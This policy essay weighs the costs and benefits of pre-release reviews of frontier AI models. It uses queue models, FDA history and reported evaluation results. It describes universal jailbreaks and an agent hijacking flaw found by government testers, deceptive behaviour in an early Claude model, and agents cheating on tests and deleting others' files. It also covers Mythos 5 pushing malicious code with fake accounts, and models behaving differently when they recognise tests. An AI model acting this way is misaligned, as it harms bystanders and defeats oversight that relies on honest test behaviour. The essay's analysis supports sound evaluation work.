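A 30-day review can delay a release by 30 days or not at all, depending mainly on what the developer would otherwise have done in that time.

### Calculating the added delay

Start counting on the day a model is ready to test. Let v be the number of days after which the developer would have released it without the law. Let s be the number of days before the developer submits it for review, w the wait for a reviewer, and r the length of the review, including any fixes the reviewers require. Then:

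Added delay = s + w + r − v, or zero if the result is negative

| Case | v | s | w | r | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer submits early and a reviewer is free | 45 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 days |
| Developer submits early but has to wait | 45 | 10 | 26 | 30 | 21 days |
| Officials accept only the finished product | 45 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 25 days |
| Developer had planned a rushed launch | 14 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 26 days |

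The review lasts 30 days in every row. In the third row, the whole delay comes from a rule about when the developer may submit. Officials might want such a rule because further training can change what a model can do, so the results of a test on day 10 may not apply to the version that customers get. Officials could avoid most of the delay by testing an early version thoroughly and repeating the most important tests on the final one.

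### A later release or a slower pace?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Between September 2024 and June 2026 the best available score rose by about 14 points a year. If every release came D days late and nothing else changed, the public would be behind by:

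14 × D / 365 points

A 30-day delay corresponds to about 1.2 points and a 90-day delay to about 3.5 points. The gap between GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released the following March, is also 3.5 points. A gap of 1.2 points is well within the uncertainty of a single score, since Epoch's 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is about six points wide.

Users would notice the delay more than these averages suggest, because progress reaches them in jumps. Epoch lists 13 record-setting models in those 21 months, one every 53 days on average. If each had come out 30 days later, the public would have spent about half the period without the best model ready for release.

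The gap would not grow, however. The public would wait an extra 30 days for the first model after the law took effect, and later models would arrive at the old pace. This assumes the developer starts its next model at the usual time, which it can do during a review before release because the chips that trained the finished model are free. A review that had to finish before training began would be much more expensive if the hardware was already waiting. At the earlier rental price, 100,000 idle chips would cost about $144 million over 30 days.

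A release review could still slow the pace if the next model depended on the release of the last one. Suppose a developer produces a new model every 180 days, and let k be the share of each delay that carries over into work on the next model. The new rate of progress is:

14 × 180 / (180 + k × D) points a year

If none of a 30-day delay carries over (k = 0), the rate stays at 14 points a year and the public is 1.2 points behind after three years. If a fifth of the delay carries over, the gap by then is about 2.2 points. If all of it does, the rate falls to 12 points a year and the gap reaches 6 points by then, five times the gap with no carryover, and is still growing.

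Lost revenue is one way a delay might affect later training runs. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts the cost of individual frontier training programmes in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The $41 million that a 30-day delay would cost the developer in the earlier example is about 8 per cent of a $500 million programme. A company that paid for training entirely out of sales would have to shrink the next run or start it a little later, but one with willing investors would probably do neither.

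If a review delays release by a month, engineers wait a month longer to learn from customers where the model fails. This feedback matters more for some products than for others, and engineers also learn from staff and early partners, who could often use the model during the review.

A review slows development most seriously when it delays internal use, because developers now use their models to build the next ones. A law that required a review before internal use, as the SAFE AI draft would, could raise k well above zero. Nobody has published a good estimate of k, though it affects the long-run result more than whether the review takes 30 or 40 days.

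### How queues turn short reviews into long ones

A review office also needs enough staff for the number of models it receives. The simplest model of a queue has one team that takes submissions in order. Submissions arrive at random, and the length of a review varies a great deal around its average. In the long run:

Average time from submission to decision = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of reviews the team could complete in a year if it were always busy, and λ is the number of submissions a year. With ten submissions and capacity for twelve reviews, a submission takes six months on average, one for the review and five for the wait. With capacity for 24 reviews, the average falls to about 26 days, 15 for the review and 11 for the wait.

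Doubling the capacity therefore cuts the time by about 85 per cent. A team with capacity for twelve is busy 83 per cent of the time, so it takes months to catch up when several models arrive together. A team with twice that capacity is busy only 42 per cent of the time. The spare capacity keeps the queue short, though an official who wanted to avoid waste might see it as overstaffing.

The office could hire a second team as slow as the first instead of finding people who work twice as fast. If both teams drew from the same queue, the average would be about 37 days.

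A review that takes 26 days on average can still delay a release planned for more than 26 days after submission, because some reviews take longer than average. Suppose every developer would have released its AI model 30 days after submitting it. In this model of the review process, about 32 per cent of decisions take longer than 30 days, and the average added delay across all submissions is about 8 days, or 0.3 points on Epoch's index. With the slower single team, the average added delay is about 155 days, or nearly 6 points.

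The least certain assumption is the number of submissions. Ten a year would be about one for each of the 5 to 15 companies that the EU Code's drafters had in mind, but developers release models far more often. Epoch's data include 32 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta released between 1 January and 13 August 2026, a rate of about 52 a year. The rate falls to about 42 if models that one company released on the same day count as a single submission. Both rates exceed the team's capacity of 24 a year. The formula no longer applies when submissions exceed capacity, because the backlog keeps growing. At 42 submissions a year, it would grow by 18 submissions annually, which would take the team nine months to review.

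Many of those 32 were small, cheap versions of other models, and a law could exempt them or require only a short check. The definition of a "substantially modified" model could therefore affect delays more than the official length of a review.

Variation in review times also adds to delays. If every review took exactly a month and the slower team received ten submissions a year, each submission would take an average of three and a half months instead of six. If developers also booked evenly spaced slots in advance, no submission would have to wait for its review to start. Booking would be practical for a large training run, which a company plans months ahead, but less so for an update that engineers finish in a few weeks.

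### Compliance costs and staff time

Published estimates of the cost of complying with frontier AI rules are rough, and most of the well-known ones concern other kinds of company. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's cost, but that estimate predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistical office put the cost for a "high-risk" system at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. These sums are a serious burden for a small company selling recruitment software, but very small next to the cost of a frontier model.

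The most relevant estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It examined the strictest version of the rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation, and assumed that each model would need five extra full-time staff for between 3 and 5.3 months, paid at San Francisco rates. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the costs were:

- about €644,000 for internal evaluations;
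- about €410,000 for external evaluations;
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

The total expense is about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent of an investment of nearly €2 billion. The share was 1.34 per cent for a model trained with a hundredth as much computing. The Future Society, a nonprofit, used these results to argue for stricter rules, and its memo does not appear to name an outside funder. The percentages look smaller because the investment figures include the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. The same expense would still be small compared with the $115 million rental cost of the earlier example run, at somewhat over 1 per cent.

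*How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) looks at staff time. The US Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports from developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters, and estimated that they would take 5,000 hours a year in total. That is 333 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies, the most the department expected. Trade associations called the estimate far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested between $570,000 and $815,500 a year per company.

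Rinehart then asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as compliance officers would. ChatGPT's estimate for the first year was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. In a later article for AEI, Rinehart asked a similar question about an early version of New York's RAISE Act, and the estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 a year after that. Neither article names a sponsor. Rinehart is a critic of the RAISE Act, but even the highest estimate amounts to a year's work for about one and a half employees.

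The chatbots' answers are guesses that aren't based on experience filing compliance reports, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that they are accurate. Official estimates are not much more reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review, which found that agencies had underestimated one paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and overestimated another by more than 12 million hours.

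All these estimates leave out the precautions likely to cost the most, such as SB 1047's security measures or monitoring like OpenAI's, as well as lost time. For the developer with $5 billion in annual sales, one day's delay would cost nearly as much as The Future Society's entire compliance budget. Such a company would gladly pay for more reviewers if they made decisions faster.

### What drug approval shows about delay

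American drug regulation offers the longest record of what happens when companies need permission to sell a product. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs worked. The agency had previously reviewed only safety. The number of new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient not sold before, fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70.

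Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much of the fall in new drugs was due to the law. He used a statistical model of the earlier drug market to predict how many new drugs there would have been without it. The prediction was about 41 a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an account by critics of the agency. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

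This comparison assumes the old pattern would have continued without the law. Other economists offered different explanations for the decline, and a model fitted to data from the 1950s cannot rule out that companies were running out of easy discoveries. The comparison is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because a few years without one are little evidence of how many the law prevented.

The 1962 law delayed drugs and also made them more expensive to develop, so companies developed fewer, which lowered the rate of progress. The compliance costs estimated for frontier AI developers are too small to have a similar effect, but a law that required something like a clinical trial for every model might.

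Fast approval can be valuable when a product meets an urgent need. *Peltzman Revisited* found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A frontier model that could help defenders repair software during a wave of cyberattacks might also deserve an accelerated review.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for review deadlines. In 2002 the General Accounting Office reported that the median approval time for standard drugs had roughly halved. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the average number of approvals using priority review, a faster process for important drugs, more than doubled after the fees began. Under the queue model, extra capacity would produce this kind of improvement, but Congress and the agency also changed other rules over the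 period.

*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* reports that Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines and that these approvals were linked to more safety problems once the drugs were on sale. The deadlines may have led the FDA to rush its reviews. Alternatively, the difficult applications may have been the ones still undecided as the deadline approached, and those drugs might have caused more problems however long the FDA had taken.

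An AI review office would face the same pressure. In the queue model, if reviews average 30 days, about 37 per cent take longer than that even when there is no wait for a reviewer. A strict 30-day limit would force officials to approve models they had not finished testing, or to refuse them and make the developer start again. A limit that officials could extend once, with written reasons, would allow for difficult cases without leaving a developer to wait indefinitely.

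### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A review of an AI model can be both short and thorough, because much of the testing can go faster with more computers. Drug trials, by contrast, take years because patients take time to get better or worse, however much money is spent. Some AI tests do still depend on people, including trials of whether novices can plan an attack with a model's help.

A frontier model is also soon out of date, whereas a drug stays the same for decades. At the pace in Epoch's data, a one-year review would leave the public about seven record-setting models behind. But while a patient waiting for the first effective treatment for a disease may have nothing, someone waiting for a new model can normally keep using the previous one, which is only a few points worse.

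Drugs and AI models also cause different kinds of harm. A bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, and doctors can notice the pattern and stop prescribing it. The main victims of a biological attack planned with a chatbot would be people who had never used it. Nobody can recall published model weights the way regulators can withdraw a drug from pharmacies. The drug evidence is therefore much more useful for understanding how a review office behaves when it is short of staff or time than for deciding how many days an AI review should last.

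### When is slower adoption worthwhile?

Economists have approached that question with mathematical models of new technologies. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how powerful the technology has become. In simplified form, an industry should switch when:

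G > p × h × n × L

An industry should switch now only if G, the yearly gain from switching, is more than p × h × n × L. Here p is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, h is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, n is the chance of being unable to switch back, and L is the lasting loss to an industry that is stuck. In the main example, p starts at 20 per cent, h is 5 per cent and n is 50 per cent, so the yearly gain must be more than 0.5 per cent of the lasting loss to justify switching.

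As years pass without a disaster, p falls, and more industries should switch. In the example, it takes about 40 years for all of them to switch. If the new technology improves faster, it takes almost 60, because the possible damage also grows faster and, when future gains are very large, a short wait loses only a small share of them. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. In the model, private companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage.

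Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. An important one for a review before release is that society learns about the danger only by waiting, and learns slowly. With the example's numbers, 30 uneventful days reduce the probability of the disastrous kind from 20 per cent to 19.93 per cent, so a month's delay without testing would be almost worthless. The model supports gradual adoption over decades, but it supports a 30-day review only if the reviewers can learn much more in a month than they would by waiting.

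*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology, so delay teaches them nothing. The model has two periods. Suppose the benefit in each is 1, any harm is 3, and a benefit in the second period is worth 0.9 as much as one in the first. With a 40 per cent chance of harm, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2. But there is a 60 per cent chance that no harm appears, in which case society can safely continue and gain 0.9 in the second period. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.34, so it is better to adopt immediately and stop if harm appears.

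With these numbers, immediate adoption is worthwhile up to a 49 per cent chance of harm if society can reverse the adoption. If it cannot, immediate full adoption is the best choice only when the chance of harm is below about 21 per cent. The reversible case resembles a model that a company runs itself, and the irreversible case resembles a model with published weights.

But switching off a model does not undo what someone has already done with it. Gans mainly discussed harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which the paper describes as having precedents. Learning from use is often sensible for those harms. It is a terrible way to find out whether a model can help someone start a pandemic, because we would find out only after the pandemic had started. Acemoglu and Lensman add that any chance of large, irreversible damage justifies a longer delay, even when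 the expected damage is small.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. They assume that a company gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does, that nobody can reduce the technology's scale once it has grown, and that the regulator does not know exactly what the company knows. The regulator then gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the company may expand the technology in each period and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives. Among policies with the same guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon.

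Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does not determine how high the speed limit should be, but it suggests that a staged release may be better than keeping an AI system from everyone for a fixed period. A developer could give the system to a few vetted organisations, then to paying customers, and publish the weights only much later, if at all. Each stage would produce evidence from real use while limiting the damage if the system proved dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that a speed limit remains the best policy when waiting gives people time to reduce the danger. For example, software companies might use the wait to repair flaws the new system had found, so that they are fixed before attackers can get access to it.

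## Do checks before release make models safer?

A check before release makes a model safer if testers find a real problem, the developer makes a change in response, and the change reduces harm. Outside testers have often found serious flaws, and developers have fixed many of them, but there is much less evidence that the fixes reduced harm. The disasters that frontier bills are meant to prevent have not happened, so nobody can count how many the checks have prevented.

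### Flaws that outside testers found

The best-documented cases come from 2025. That May, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user, and then in GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models that did not refuse requests, and the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the company responded with engineering fixes, further training for its filters and changes to how it enforced its rules.

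AISI had at least six weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent on 17 July, and three more before GPT-5. Even so, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 safety documentation that one of AISI's jailbreaks got past every layer of protection and that the company was still patching it. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would in practice have set off enough alerts to lose their account.

AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, also tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous answers. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that one universal jailbreak had exposed a weakness so basic that the company restructured the safeguards instead of patching the single flaw.

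Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025. It found so much deceptive behaviour that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic discovered it had accidentally left out some training data meant to prevent related behaviour, and trained the model further before launching it in May. Anthropic's own tests suggested the problem had largely gone, but Apollo had tested only the early version. Anthropic also said Apollo's findings largely matched its own, so it might have fixed the model without outside help.

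CAISI had an early look at ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, but it found two security flaws only when it attacked the released version. Together, the flaws let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

Outside findings from 2026 are harder to connect to changes by developers. According to Forkast, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating (exploiting bugs in the test to improve its score) than in any public model it had evaluated before. OpenAI released the model anyway and has not publicly described any change it made because of METR's result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with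 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave Astra stronger safeguards, but its own staff had already warned that the model might be critically good at hacking, so Irregular's result probably did more to confirm that decision than to cause it.

| Tester and model | Found before release? | What the developer changed | Evidence of less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Yes | Many fixes, one unfinished at GPT-5's launch | No measure of actual misuse |
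| AISI and CAISI: Anthropic's classifiers | Some versions were prototypes | Restructured the safeguards | No measure of actual misuse |
| Apollo Research: early Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Trained the model further | Anthropic's own tests |
| CAISI: ChatGPT Agent | No | Closed two security flaws | The attack stopped working |
| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Nothing published | None |
| Irregular: GPT-6 Astra | Probably | Stronger safeguards, probably planned already | None |

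The nearest thing to a measure of reduced harm is how long experts need to break a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. That delay should stop many casual users, but it would not stop a well-organised group, which could easily spend a day on the problem. Developers did much of the work on these safeguards themselves, so the improvement is only partly due to outside testing.

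### Claude Mythos 5 on the open internet

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The models had internet access, and their safeguards against hacking were switched off. AISI found that in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

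In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the maintainer refused and that AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, before the discovery, but its own checks had already identified this kind of problem. Anthropic wrote in the launch documentation that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that measurements of the model's internal workings suggested it was aware of breaking the rules. Anthropic nevertheless rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an existing model, Claude Opus 4.8. It either underestimated the problem or decided that a small group of security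 professionals could manage it.

The model may have acted as it did because it believed everything was part of the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The institute then reran the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less common. Models from other companies showed similar results.

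Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a developer could otherwise dismiss almost any alarming result by pointing out that the model had suspected a test.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often wrote that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. The answer matters because better training should carry over to real use, while good behaviour that depends on recognising a test would not.

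A more realistic test might settle the question, but the incident happened because the test was realistic. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. This protects bystanders, but it also gives a model another clue that it is being tested.

Misconduct can be hard to find even after it has happened. Anthropic discovered four incidents in which a misconfiguration let Claude reach the open internet during tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic says its first search of the records missed one of them, and that it later had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for others. That search found nothing else as serious.

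### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can examine a developer's argument that its models are safe, as well as test the models themselves. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic also revised a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and METR (2026) reviewed both versions, by which time customers had been using the model for weeks.

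Anthropic's next full report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, as "low". The company had rated it "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them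 think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

A finding that a model is safe because its abilities are limited no longer holds once those abilities improve. If the reviewers are right, Anthropic could reach the same conclusion about a much stronger model only with better evidence about its safeguards and behaviour, because the reviewers found the existing evidence on both inadequate.

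Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. It later agreed to give METR eight weeks of much wider access. With fuller access to a different part of the evidence, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

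Wider access made it harder for METR to show its evidence. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely, but readers have to trust METR that the evidence supports them. That is better than having to trust Anthropic, but it leaves other experts little to check.

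These reviews affected Anthropic's documents and its terms for admitting outsiders. No public evidence suggests that they delayed or changed a model, and most of them came after the models were in use.

### Would a minimum standard bind anyone?

A legal minimum can make a difference only if some developers behave worse than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, suggests that some do. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

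Here is what would happen to some of these models if a law set a maximum cheating rate:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | 5 per cent limit | 10 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Fail | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | Fail | Fail |
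| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX's AI division) | 50.9% | Fail | Fail |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Fail | Fail |

Either limit would constrain Google and SpaceX but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google could probably comply, since Gemini 4 Neon cheats far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The standard would therefore achieve its supporters' aim of bringing careless releases closer to the best current practice without delaying companies that already comply.

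The exact limit would be difficult to defend, though. A model's score is its average over 25 scenarios, so always cheating in one scenario instead of never cheating there would worsen the score by 4 points. That is about the gap between Claude Fable 5.2, which passes at 5 per cent, and Gemini 4 Neon, which fails. The difference between 4 per cent and 50 per cent is much too large for one scenario to explain. A regulator could safely use such a test to catch very bad results but should not use it to rank the good ones.

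Regulators can reasonably worry about a high cheating rate in a very capable model, even though cheating such as deleting a colleague's file is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test, which is the same kind of conduct with greater skill. A law based only on training compute might miss the worst model in the table, a Google Flash model, because Flash is Google's smaller, cheaper line.

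Gray Swan's tests of safeguards show a smaller gap. Its attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, ten would break Astra about 25 per cent of the time and Neon about 47 per cent. A hundred would break Astra about 95 per cent of the time and Neon almost always. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the attacker long before the hundredth. Still, a limit on the success rate of a single attempt would give little assurance of protection against a persistent attacker unless the law also required the developer to detect and stop repeated attempts.

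### Why a danger threshold is hard to set

If a law barred the release of any model that made it substantially easier for a beginner to produce a biological weapon, someone would have to measure how much a model helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this question so far. In a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models.

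Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so the models did not help on this measure. Before the trial, however, Hong and colleagues had noted that leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. A regulator might therefore have judged these models dangerous based on the written tests but harmless based on the trial.

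The trial does not establish that the models were harmless either. So few people in either group succeeded that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. The models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubling would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, and laboratory space for all of them.

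The partial results were more worrying. In one task, growing cells in the laboratory, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. A legal threshold of 1.5 times would fall near the middle of that range, so the developer and the government could each have cited the study in their favour.

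The trial was also slow. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had released several stronger models. Running a trial like this for every release would delay each one by months. Regulators will have to rely mostly on quicker, less realistic tests and use occasional large trials to check how far those tests can be trusted.

### Is it true that checks bring no safety benefit?

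Outside testers can find problems that developers have missed. In 2025, AISI and CAISI found ways through safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had built and tested, and both companies acknowledged it. Outside testers are probably less likely to find something new when they look for general bad behaviour, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4, because developers see a great deal of it in their own testing.

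It could also mean that findings have no consequences. As far as outsiders can tell, that is sometimes true, as with METR's result on GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers generally fix specific flaws in safeguards, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over the results of its own tests. A finding about a model's general tendencies is harder to act on, because the engineers may have no quick fix and the company has to choose between a delay and a risk it cannot measure.

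The fixes may make no difference, because attackers may find another way in or use another company's model. Nobody has good data on this. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, participants broke all 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 per cent for the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent for the least resistant. An attacker who fails with one model can try another. This weakens the case for voluntary improvements at a few companies. It supports requirements that cover all of the most capable models, provided that less capable models cannot give the same help.

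The critics' best argument is that developers would do the useful checks anyway. All the outside tests described above were voluntary, so they show that testing can help, but not that requiring it by law would help more. How much a law could add depends on the companies that test less, or that would test less in a hurry, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o. Gray Swan's figures suggest that some developers could improve a lot, but a testing requirement might not make them do so. A requirement merely to run tests, such as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's, would let a company publish a cheating rate of 63 per cent and still release the model.

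Checks before release make models safer when skilled outsiders with good access test the safeguards by attacking them, but checks may have almost no benefit when they end in a report that nobody has to act on.

### Does passing a test show that a model is safe?

Some supporters of testing make the opposite mistake and treat a clean result as proof of safety. Part of the trouble is simple arithmetic. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that testers see nothing wrong in n runs is:

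(1 − p)^n

At the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5, about 21 per cent, testers would have about a 10 per cent chance of missing the behaviour in ten runs. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of missing it even in 43 runs, and would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Yet at that rate, a company whose customers ran the agent a million times a day would have about 1,000 daily incidents.

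The formula also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers would measure a rate of 0.4 per cent. Tests can also overstate the rate, as when a model misbehaves because it recognises that the task isn't real.

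Testers can make their checks more thorough. AISI found no sabotage of safety research in simulated tests of three earlier Anthropic models, one of them before its release, but its method might have missed a model that acts only when it estimates a high chance of success. In a later round, AISI added "continuation" tests, which start the model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it continues. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued 7 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. It warned against reading too much into these results, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

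Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for checking, since AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating. All five models in that study tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving finished models, including better prompting and access to tools. They estimated that most of these techniques raised performance on the relevant benchmarks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Attackers and ordinary customers will keep finding such techniques for months after testing ends.

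Sometimes the model itself changes after it is tested. In May 2026, about a month after the original launch of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version. In 3 of 10 attempts, it completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A developer can partly avoid this problem by testing the exact version it releases, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this doesn't catch risks that the developer doesn't test for. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which compares eight developers, notes that Anthropic ran no tests for chemical risk.

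And safeguards that work in a test may not be running in practice. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not operate on 133 million conversations with its contractors. Testers who attacked the filters before a launch would have learned how well they worked, but could not have known that the company had left some conversations unfiltered.

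### Which checks work best?

The evidence is strongest for checks that continue after release. The two flaws CAISI found were in a released product, and Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. No test on release day could have revealed what a later version of Mythos Preview would do. A company can easily recheck and repair a model it runs itself, but it cannot repair published weights in this way, so the weights need more thorough testing before release.

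These checks can run on a regular schedule instead of being tied to releases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whether or not the companies planned to sell them. Regular assessments like these don't delay any particular launch, and they also cover dangers that arise while models are used internally.

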